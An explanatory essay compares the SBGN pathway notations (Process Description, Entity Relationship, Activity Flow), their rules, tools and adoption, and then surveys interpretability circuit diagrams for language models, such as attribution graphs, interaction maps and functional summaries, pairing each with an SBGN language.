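This drawing is invalid in all three languages. A stimulation arc has to end on a process in PD and on a relationship in ER, but here it ends on a pool. AF allows an arrow between two activities, but it has no pools or processes. A reader who tries to make sense of the arrow anyway has at least four options:

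| Possible meaning of the arrow | Effect of extra MEK | Effect just after U0126 blocks MEK |
|---|---|---|
| MEK speeds up the process that adds the phosphates | More ERK has both phosphates | ERK stays active until phosphatases act on it |
| MEK protects the phosphates from phosphatases | More ERK has both phosphates | ERK loses its phosphates faster |
| MEK makes ERK that already has both phosphates work faster | The same amount of ERK has both phosphates, but it is more active | ERK keeps its phosphates but becomes less active |
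| MEK raises ERK's activity in some unspecified way | ERK is more active | ERK becomes less active, at an unknown speed |

A biologist would choose the first meaning because they already know what MEK does. Readers of the old MAPK drawings relied on the same kind of knowledge, and SBGN was supposed to make that unnecessary. The bar from U0126 is also ambiguous because it could mean that the drug leaves less free MEK or that it makes each MEK molecule less active.

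SBGN could remove the ambiguity by defining what such an arrow means. For example, it could add a rule that an influence on a pool always speeds up the processes that produce it. But someone would have to write a rule for every useful connection between symbols from different languages, and the result would be a fourth language with its own grammar. Meaning is therefore a strong argument against combining the languages as they stand, but it doesn't rule out designing a single language to replace all three.

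The three languages overlap a little in what they can express. PD can show omitted and uncertain processes, and it has an ellipse for a molecule whose type is unknown. ER lets an author draw the phosphorylated form of a protein as a separate entity, much like a PD pool. These overlaps don't cause the confusion that mixing languages would, because each symbol has a meaning within the grammar of its own language.

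### How SBGN keeps the languages apart

The restriction on mixing languages follows from the tables of permitted connections in the three specifications, which list the nodes where each kind of arc can start and end. The grammar chapters contain no explicit ban. PD's table has no activities and AF's has no processes, so neither language has a valid way to connect an activity to a process. The terminology also implies one language per map, since Balci and colleagues define a PD map as a representation of a biological system in the PD language.

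Programs store and exchange maps in a file format called SBGN-ML, which has a place to declare the map's language. A reference page for the format, data2type's *map*, lists 13 permitted values for this declaration. Each specifies only one language, with its Level and version, such as ER Level 1 Version 2.

However, the declaration is optional, and the format's schema, which defines how a file must be structured, doesn't include each language's rules. Someone could save the mixed map of MEK and ERK as a PD file without breaking the schema. Data2type notes that a separate program, a validator, has to check the language's rules.

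*Newt* (Balci, Siper and colleagues, 2020) describes a web-based editor that includes such a check for PD maps. If a map breaks the rules, the editor shows the user the errors one at a time and offers fixes where possible. For example, a dissociation process can have only one consumption arc, because it represents one complex splitting.

A map can pass validation and still be biologically wrong. For example, a grammar check won't detect that a catalysis arc starts from the wrong kinase. But it does ensure that each arc has a defined meaning, so a biologist who disagrees with the map knows which claim to dispute.

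### When authors mix them anyway

Newt also lets users make hybrid maps, which combine symbols from different sets. It has sets for PD, AF and the Simple Interaction Format (SIF), a basic format for relationships between pairs of molecules. Balci, Siper and colleagues explain that users who make hybrid maps have to give up the validation checks. A program can't validate a hybrid map because there is no grammar for the combination to check it against.

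CellDesigner's detailed diagrams resemble PD maps, but it also offers a reduced notation in which arcs run directly from one molecule to another, without a reaction in between. An author can use arcs from both notations in the same diagram.

The best argument for hybrid maps is that biologists understand some parts of a pathway much better than others. An author who uses only PD may have to invent details or leave out a well-supported effect, and one who uses only AF has to leave out chemistry they know.

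Rougny and colleagues tested a cell-cycle map that included links from proteins to genes, which weren't valid PD. Leaving these links out made the model worse because they held important information. But a computer couldn't use them until the team had decided which form of the protein E2F1 the links referred to.

How much trouble a mixed map causes depends on its purpose. In a published figure, a caption can explain what an unusual arrow means. If the map is also the input to a simulation, someone has to translate each of those arrows into a process or a rule, and two modellers may do it differently.

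### Connecting maps without mixing them

An author can keep the languages separate and still connect related maps. Within one language, the main tool is the submap, a box with labelled handles that match tags on a separate drawing. In Balci and colleagues' map of how cells respond to insulin-like growth factor, one such box contains the whole MAPK cascade and connects to the rest of the map through RAS and ERK.

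Submaps can't combine languages. In PD, both the main map and the submap have to be PD maps. For AF, Mi and colleagues give a test that it should be possible to put the submap back into the main map by removing the handles and merging the matching nodes. A PD submap in an AF map would fail this test because ERK's activity and a pool of ERK molecules are different things and can't be merged. ER doesn't have submaps yet, and Sorokin and colleagues left them for a future Level.

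Notes can also connect maps in different languages. A note in AF or ER can link to outside information, so a note on the AF arrow from MEK to ERK could link to a PD map of the phosphorylation. The small labels on AF nodes also help connect the maps, since their shapes match those of PD's pools. Software can highlight the matching parts of two maps, as Vogt and colleagues' program does for PD and AF.

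In 2009 the designers argued that three languages would be manageable because engineers already use several kinds of diagram. Electronics engineers use block diagrams and circuit diagrams, and software engineers use the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing programs. A UML class diagram is a little like ER because it shows each kind of object once, with its relationships to other kinds. A UML state diagram is closer to PD because it shows how an object changes from one state to another. Balci and colleagues also use UML to classify PD's glyphs.

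The comparison supports having several types of diagram, but not keeping them strictly apart. UML's specification lets authors combine elements from different types, for instance by placing a state diagram inside a diagram of a system's structure. Mixing is easier in UML because the diagrams are views of one underlying model, in which each element is defined once. SBGN has no such model, so an author who corrects a PD map of ERK has to work out whether the ER map needs to change too.

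## How has the three-way split worked in practice?

PD is by far the most widely used of the three languages. AF comes a distant second, and ER has hardly caught on.

SBGN keeps a list of software and databases that support the notation, with a tick for each language. In April 2024 it had 25 current tools and 17 databases and disease maps. A disease map brings together the mechanisms known to play a part in one disease, in a form that software can read. The ticks add up as follows:

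| | Listed | PD | AF | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Converters and viewers | 11 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Modelling tools and map servers | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All current tools | 25 | 25 | 6 | 4 |
| Databases and disease maps | 17 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 25 tools support only PD. So do large databases such as Reactome and BioModels, and the maps of Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, rheumatoid arthritis and COVID-19. AsthmaMap is the only resource with two languages, PD and AF.

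These numbers are rough and probably undercount AF. SBGN warns that its list may be incomplete, and the list omits CyFi-MAP, an AF map of cystic fibrosis. CyFi-MAP runs on MINERVA, a platform for browsing maps online, but the list gives MINERVA a tick only for PD. An older list by SBGN Bricks also showed the PANTHER database supporting AF as well as PD. Fixing these gaps would add a few ticks for AF and none for ER. A tick shows only that a tool can handle a language, not how many maps people have drawn in that language.

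The specifications show a similar imbalance. PD has had two new versions since 2015, one in 2019 and one in January 2026, while the latest versions of ER and AF still seem to be those from 2015. *Specifications of standards in systems and synthetic biology* (Golebiewski, Bader and colleagues, 2024) lists the 2015 versions as current, and SBGN's website still did so shortly before the new PD version came out.

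In the fairly modest 2026 revision of PD, Balci and colleagues tidied the terminology, clarified some of the content, and updated figures and rules. A standard can go unrevised because it works well, so the age of the other two specifications isn't strong evidence of neglect. But ER still lacks the submaps that its editors put off in 2015.

### A map that chose AF

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease caused by mutations in the gene for CFTR, a protein that lets chloride and bicarbonate ions through the cell membrane. About 70% of people with the disease have a mutation called F508del. It makes the protein fold wrongly, and the cell destroys most of it before it reaches the membrane. *CyFi-MAP* (Pereira, Mazein and colleagues, 2021) contains one map of the normal protein's life, from production to breakdown, and another for the mutant protein. The two maps have 618 nodes and 420 edges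 in total.

The team chose AF because they wanted a compact, sequential and readable format, and because AF can include influences whose mechanism is unknown. They described ER as showing mechanisms without a sequence, which wouldn't have suited a map that follows a protein through its life.

But the result isn't quite AF, because its nodes stand for proteins, ions and complexes rather than activities. Its edge colours also have fixed meanings, such as orange for movement and blue for making a new product. Colour isn't supposed to carry meaning in SBGN, and AF has no arc for movement. One blue line shows an enzyme turning one lipid into another, the kind of chemistry PD was designed for.

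Pereira and colleagues use the "activation" edge for ordinary binding, so a reader can't tell from the edge alone whether a protein that binds to CFTR makes it more active. This brings back some of the ambiguity that SBGN was meant to remove. The team mostly included interactions supported by at least two publications, and looked for experiments that detect physical contact between proteins. The edge is ambiguous because those experiments show that two proteins bind, but not what the binding does.

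ER has a symbol for that kind of fact, so in this respect it would have matched the evidence better than AF. But it would have made the protein's path through the cell, which the map was meant to show, much harder to follow. Pereira and colleagues plan to add a PD diagram for some of the details, such as how the cell attaches sugars to CFTR while the protein folds. This pairing is close to the one SBGN's designers recommended in 2009.

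### A map that chose PD

The circadian clock is a network of genes and proteins that keeps a cell on a roughly 24-hour rhythm and interacts with the cell cycle. In *A detailed map of coupled circadian clock and cell cycle*, Rougny, Paulevé and colleagues (2021) drew a PD map of the clock from 190 references. They wanted a map that a computer could turn into a model of the clock's behaviour and that they could merge with an existing map of the cell cycle. The cell cycle map was in PD, which largely determined their choice of language.

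The clock map has 156 entity pools and 118 processes, and the merged map has 348 pools and 285 processes. Although the two original maps shared a language, they named some things differently and showed different amounts of detail about phosphorylation sites, so the team listed the necessary changes by hand and wrote a program to make them. The program can repeat the merger whenever either map changes.

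The team then used the permissive rules that Rougny helped develop in 2016 to turn the merged map into a model. They tried 24 starting states. From 16 of them, the model could go through the clock's four phases in the right order four times. The other eight lacked two molecules that the clock needs to start, and from those the model couldn't reach any phase.

A model that can follow the right order might also be able to follow wrong ones, so the team blocked each phase in turn, as in 2016. The next phase became unreachable in only one of four cases for the clock and in four of six for the cell cycle. The model also couldn't repeat the cell cycle, at least partly because the map has no process that uses up the complex marking the end of DNA copying.

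One of these failures shows a drawback of PD. The model could enter the G2 phase without completing the phase before it, in which DNA is copied. There is strong evidence that a protein complex active late in DNA copying helps to activate the complex that marks G2. Rougny and colleagues left this influence out because nobody knows its mechanism, whereas AF could have shown it with a single arrow.

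Still, PD was useful for the job they chose it for. They ran the checks repeatedly while building the clock map and used the results to find and add missing processes, such as protein breakdown and movement around the cell. The finished model also predicted that a clock protein called NR1D1 can hold back cell division. This agrees with earlier experiments in which drugs that activate NR1D1 stopped tumour cells from multiplying.

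CyFi-MAP stretched the AF notation to show more than it allows, while the clock map kept to PD and so had to leave out something its team had good reason to believe. Neither team drew its map in a second language for comparison, so these cases show why people choose a language but not whether another would have served them better.

### Do people read the maps correctly?

There seems to be no published experiment on whether people read SBGN maps faster or more accurately than informal diagrams, or on whether one of the three languages suits a task better than the others. A small study may have been missed, but SBGN's literature doesn't rely on one. *Design considerations for representing systems biology information*, by two of SBGN's developers, bases its layout advice, such as limiting crossing lines, partly on general research into graph drawing. It doesn't report a test of SBGN's symbols.

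So far there is only advice from experienced users on which language to choose. Touré and colleagues suggest PD for a biochemist, who will usually want to see the molecules and their interactions in detail, and AF for a cancer researcher interested in the feedback loops of one type of cell. They recommend ER for avoiding combinatorial explosion but don't name a typical reader for it. The advice is sensible, but it is still a guess about what readers can do with each kind of map.

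Researchers in software engineering and business computing have run dozens of experiments on how well people understand process diagrams, and their methods would suit SBGN. Marshall and colleagues describe two by Gross and Doerr, who compared two notations, UML activity diagrams and event-driven process chains. In the first, students had a tutorial in one notation and then 60 minutes to draw diagrams by hand. The researchers counted the elements and errors in the drawings. In the second, people with no experience of either notation answered 14 questions about finished diagrams and looked for mistakes in faulty ones.

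A fair SBGN version would be harder to design. If one group had the PD map of MEK, ERK and U0126 and another had the AF map, the AF group would probably be quicker to say what the drug does to ERK. But they couldn't say whether ERK would still work without its threonine, because the AF map doesn't contain that information. The researchers would need to separate questions whose answers aren't in the map from questions that readers get wrong.

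They would also have to test people who use several maps together, as the designers recommended for AF. Someone with both maps of MEK and ERK has to realise that one AF node corresponds to four pools in PD, and that the bar from the drug corresponds to a binding process. Software that highlights matching parts, like Vogt and colleagues' program, ought to help. An experiment could check this by giving half the readers the software and the other half plain drawings.

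In the closest study to this, *Exploring Comprehension Strategies of Modular Process Models*, researchers tracked the eye movements of 25 people reading process diagrams split into modules and asked them to think aloud. All the modules were the same kind of diagram, so the task was more like following PD submaps than combining PD with ER or AF.

Participants in that study averaged 6.05 on ten true-or-false questions, mostly about the rules of the diagrams, when guessing would give about 5. This should worry designers of formal notations, because eighteen of the participants already knew something about process modelling and more than half of the group came from computer science. The group was small and had no reason to know SBGN, but biologists may well be no better at remembering rules. Forgotten rules would cause the most trouble in ER, where meaning can depend on whether a bar is single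 or double.

### Why do so few people use ER?

Software for drawing ER maps already existed, so a lack of tools does not explain their limited use. The older list by SBGN Bricks has seven drawing tools, and two of them, the Edinburgh Pathway Editor and SBGN-ED, supported all three languages. At that point ER had as many editors as AF.

Projects that used SBGN-ED could therefore have chosen ER, but the best-known ones chose PD. According to *Design considerations*, these include MetaCrop (a database of crop metabolism), RIMAS (a set of maps of gene regulation in plant seeds) and the COVID-19 Disease Map.

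A lack of other software for ER could still matter. SBGN-ED can turn models and pathways from other sources into PD maps, and PD maps into AF, but *Design considerations* lists no translation into ER. None of the seven modelling tools and map servers on SBGN's list supports ER. Some other programs do, such as the converter CySBGN, which is listed as supporting all three languages, and the rule-based program rxncon. But in general, someone who chooses PD can start from an existing pathway, run the result as a model and publish it on a server, while someone who chooses ER has to do much more of this work without software support.

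This also gives PD an advantage that grows with use. Eight of the 17 databases and disease maps include maps made in CellDesigner, which supports only PD, and each finished PD map gives the next team another map they may want to merge with, as the clock team did. However, use could instead be driving software support, since developers have little reason to support a language that nobody uses. The lists don't show whether use or support came first.

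Another possibility is that few authors need what ER offers. This is probably true for metabolism, because PD suits it better. It is less obvious for disease maps, which contain many signalling proteins with several phosphorylation sites. But PD authors mostly avoid the combinatorial explosion by drawing only the forms that seem to matter. In the clock map, about 120 of the 156 pools are forms or complexes of 43 proteins, an average of fewer than three per protein, whereas a protein with three independent sites would have eight possible forms.

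That could mean the map didn't need the other forms, or that they were left out because PD would have made it unreadable. CyFi-MAP suggests some demand for what ER can do, because it had a large collection of binding results and no proper AF symbol for them. Modellers who work with independent rules clearly need ER's abilities too, but they can write the rules as text and may never want a diagram.

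The last explanation is that ER is too difficult. Both its editors and Tiger and colleagues found parts of it hard to follow, but these are experts' opinions, and nobody seems to have measured how well ordinary readers understand it. Difficulty also can't explain the whole pattern, because AF is probably the easiest of the three languages and only one of the 17 databases and disease maps uses it. Ease of reading may still have helped AF do slightly better than ER.

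The evidence rules out a lack of editors as the main reason authors avoided ER, but it can't separate difficulty from lack of need, since either would lead authors with a free choice to avoid it. A reader experiment could help by testing whether biologists with an hour's training can answer questions about CaMKII as well from an ER map as from a PD map. If they could, difficulty would be a much less convincing explanation.

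## What do diagrams of circuits in language models show?

Researchers draw three main kinds of circuit diagram. Attribution graphs cover a single input, interaction maps cover any input, and functional summaries show named groups of features or other components. Only the attribution graph has an established name.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's information separately, using units called neurons. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Finally, the model gives every possible next token a score.

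Neurons make poor nodes for a diagram because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Most recent diagrams therefore use features instead.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the most widely used method at the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Its units are called features. Training penalises the transcoder for activating many features at once, which tends to give each one a narrower meaning than a neuron has. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

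Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the largest version had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that were easy for the original model or that it got wrong.

Half is too low for a reliable explanation, so the team corrects the replacement model separately for each prompt. They measure what the features did not reproduce and add it back as an error term. They also copy over the original model's fixed attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of tokens. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it could reach that output in a different way, so the graph is a hypothesis about the original model.

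The graph has four kinds of node:

| Node | What it stands for | Can have incoming edges? |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One token of the prompt | No |
| Feature | A feature that is active at one token | Yes |
| Error | What the features failed to reproduce at one layer and token | No |
| Output | A candidate for the next token | Yes |

The strength of an edge is the activity of its source multiplied by the weight between source and target:

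*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge between them has a strength of 2. Edges can also be negative. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active only if this total passes a threshold. The edges can be added this way because the attention patterns are held fixed. Otherwise, changing one feature could also change the weights between others.

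Error nodes show that something unexplained affected the result, but a reader can't trace them back any further. In one test, the prompt was a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the features related to refusal.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so they are missing from the graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

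### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least important parts. They first ignore the signs of the edges and scale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If the matrix *A* contains these scaled edges, *A*² gives the influence along two-step paths, *A*³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is:

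*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

They chose these thresholds by hand, and other choices give quite different graphs. For one prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, they reported:

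| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors, and it counts pruned nodes as errors. Many graphs are larger than this one, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning.

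### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs and a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

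The researchers labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them, then grouped related features by hand. In their simplified diagram, the "Dallas" group promotes the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group promotes a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin", a group of features that make the model more likely to output "Austin". The researchers concluded that the model takes the two steps but also uses a shortcut.

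To test the diagram, they changed the activity of each group in the original model:

| Change | Effect on other groups | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" become less active, while "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" become less active, while "Texas" barely changes | Not described in the text |
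| Inhibit "say a capital" | Not described in the text | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Not described in the text | Sacramento |

For the last test, the researchers took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them on the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Some similar swaps with places that aren't US states needed stronger activation.

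Changes in the answer are better evidence than changes in the other groups, because the team's method fixes part of the model's activity during an intervention, which guarantees that some direct effects between features will match the graph. Inhibition was also a strong intervention. It set features to a negative multiple of their normal activity because Ameisen and colleagues found that setting them to zero often didn't change the output much. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

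*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several organisations, reports a similar result for Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The model's graph for a reworded Dallas prompt contained both the step through Texas and shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt was one of these. They estimate that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Another team might give a figure other than a quarter, since it depends on what the researchers find satisfying.

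Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects in exactly the right order. In related tests, predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers but much worse for later ones.

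### Adding attention

The original graphs show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model took it from that token. Ameisen and colleagues use the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't explain why the model copied that word and not another, because the method holds fixed the attention patterns that determine this.

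Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. An attention head compares the current token, called the query, with each earlier token, called a key. The higher a key's score, the more information the head takes from it. If features describe both tokens, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* (query feature *i*) × (weight between *i* and *j*) × (key feature *j*)

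The two sums also include terms for bias and error. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention to a token. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs to rank. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so a reader can trace an edge to the heads behind it and then to the features that influenced where those heads attended.

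In the Sally example, some heads first copy information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" that follows it. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

Another, less expected result from this method was that the model seems to answer whether a banana is yellow without first recalling the colour of bananas and comparing it with the colour in the question. One set of heads responds when the fruit and colour match, and another when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

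These improved graphs have limitations. To keep the calculation manageable, Kamath and colleagues used features from a different kind of network, which made the effects that pass through MLPs non-linear and possibly more specific to the prompt. The method also explains each score separately, although tokens compete for a head's attention. A full explanation would include why the head ignored the other tokens, but researchers still have to look for that by hand.

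*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) approaches the same problem differently, by splitting the space in which an attention head compares tokens into readable parts. It also measures how much of each score those parts leave unexplained.

### Interaction maps and interference

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To learn that, researchers would like a map of the connections between features that holds for every prompt.

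Part of each connection is independent of the prompt. A feature writes to the residual stream in a fixed direction, and a later feature reads from it in its own fixed direction. The overlap between the two directions is called a virtual weight. Virtual weights leave out connections that pass through attention, which depend on the prompt.

The main obstacle is interference. A model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. If three features have to fit into two dimensions, the best arrangement spaces them 120 degrees apart, and the overlap between any two is cos 120° = −0.5. A map would show each feature inhibiting the other two, even if those connections serve no function in the model.

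Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced this in small artificial networks, including one that fits 100 features into 20 dimensions. In a more realistic version, the useful and useless weights overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights wouldn't have separated the two kinds. Olah and colleagues suggest that interference may be the fundamental obstacle to mapping whole models, and say that attribution graphs were largely a way to avoid it.

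One solution is to map only the features that matter for a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for saying a number that ends in 5. The map shows both of these input features, while an attribution graph for 36 + 59 includes only the first.

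For a broader map, the same team multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × (average of source activity × target activity) ÷ (average target activity)

If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. The adjustment removed many puzzling connections from a feature for naming games, but it also made some tiny weights look important. It also hides real inhibition, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time, so their connection disappears from the map.

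*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a more direct test that measured how weights affect the predictions of a one-layer model. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" favoured the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight could only make predictions worse, but it had very little effect because other parts of the model outweighed it.

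The researchers then removed the weights with the least effect on the output. Removing 70% of the weights increased the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats, so it gave the correct token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% increased the error by 0.1 nats, or about 10% less probability. This is encouraging, but the full map of the original 2.9-million-parameter model has about 331 million weights. Removing 85% would still leave roughly 50 million, far too many for anyone to read.

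Whether to delete interference weights depends on the purpose of the map. They are part of the model, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A map without these weights might be better for understanding what the model learned to do but worse for predicting its mistakes.

Some maps use a different kind of connection. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, by Deng and Jin, links features in two small Gemma 3 models according to how often those features were active together in a million tokens of text. Such a link doesn't show that one feature affects the other, since both could respond to the same word.

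It may also be possible to train models that are easier to map. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. Researchers can read circuits from the model's own parts, without first training a transcoder to imitate it. But this works most directly for models trained this way from the start, and most existing models weren't.

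### Groups named by function

Functional summaries are older than attribution graphs. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a diagram of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The diagram sorts 26 attention heads into seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce later heads' attention to "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

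Those names describe what the heads do on one kind of sentence. Kamath and colleagues label heads in the same way and warn that they don't expect a head to play only that role on other text.

In newer summaries, the nodes are usually groups of features, called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues explain supernodes with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers put the three in one group because only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym. The differences between the features might matter on a prompt about electronics.

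A group's name can be a rough description of the features in it. In a diagram of how the model identifies basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, one group includes features for the name "Michael", for Jordan and for other celebrities. It also includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The researchers included this feature because part of its behaviour was relevant to the prompt.

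They also left out parts of the graph that they considered necessary but boring, such as features that activate on maths problems. They deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, so the completeness scores for pruned graphs don't apply to these diagrams.

Grouping by hand can take one or two hours per graph, and in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, annotating activations for the Dallas example took several days. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed, but several automatic methods have appeared since. ADAG clusters components by their functional role. Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

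*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method, in which a language model describes each feature based on five texts that activate it. The model then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups that aren't useful. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features.

The automatic groups were compared with human groups from 15 graphs that people had annotated. Given a group's description, a language model had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups made from the top 50 features, compared with 10% for guessing. This test favours the automatic method, which forms its groups from the same kind of description. When the language model had to match groups to example texts instead,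 both kinds of group scored about 82%.

In their other, more informative test, they wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and ran them on Gemma 2 2B. The method found a group for the intermediate place, such as Texas, in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely, which suggests the groups correspond to a real step in the computation.

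The method ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and token. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show how the model adds. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to models that process images as well as text, human experts still worked out the final circuits.

### Shared software, but no standard notation

Much of this work uses the same software. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for making attribution graphs, with a viewer on the website Neuronpedia. Users can annotate a graph in the interface used in the original papers and change features to see how the model's output changes. By August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

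The software also affects what a graph contains. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used circuit-tracer and traced connections for only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs didn't fit easily in memory. The graph could then be pruned further for display.

The shared interface has made attribution graphs look alike, and some habits have spread with it, such as the label "say X" for features that promote a particular output. But there seems to be no standard notation with fixed symbols and rules like SBGN's. None of the main papers on attribution graphs proposes one, though someone may have elsewhere. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues end their review with a long list of open problems. It includes grouping features automatically and merging graphs from different prompts, but it doesn't mention agreeing on a notation.

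## Do neural circuit diagrams need three separate notations?

Neural circuit diagrams probably don't need three separate notations. Attribution graphs, interaction maps and functional summaries express different kinds of claim, so readers need to know which kind they are looking at, but they could learn that from a clear label on each figure. Researchers can also compute several views of a circuit from the same data, which biologists usually can't do with a pathway.

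The circuit literature doesn't seem to compare its diagrams with SBGN's languages, so the pairings below are a new comparison. The nearest published ideas are looser. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues liken the study of AI models to biology, where molecular biology, systems biology and ecology work at different levels of abstraction. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* compares testing a model with several related prompts to shining several lights on one object, each casting a different shadow. Those shadows are much like SBGN's projections.

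### Pairing the diagrams with the languages

An attribution graph is most like a PD map. PD gives a protein a separate node for each form it takes, and an attribution graph gives a feature a separate node for each token where it is active. Both let a reader trace a result back step by step.

An interaction map is most like an ER map. Each feature appears once, and the connections show what it could affect, whether or not it does so on a particular prompt.

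A functional summary is most like an AF map. Its nodes are named for what they do, its arrows mean "promotes" or "inhibits", and whoever draws it decides how finely to divide the nodes.

However, attribution graphs and interaction maps are more closely related than PD and ER are. Dividing an edge's strength by the activity of its source gives the weight between the two features, so a researcher can work out part of an interaction map from an attribution graph. They can't work out all of it, because the graph omits inactive features and some of its edges pass through attention.

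### Dallas, Texas and Austin in three forms

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the Dallas example on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it finds 257 neurons whose effect on the answer exceeded a threshold. It then sorts 23 of them, chosen for their especially meaningful descriptions, into six groups: "Capital", "State", "Dallas", "Texas", "Say a capital" and "Say Austin".

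An attribution graph of this case has a node for each of the 257 neurons and a number on each edge. A functional summary has a box for each of the six groups. Nobody seems to have published an interaction map for state capitals, but one would include the links from Oakland to California and from California to Sacramento, as well as similar links for Texas and every other state.

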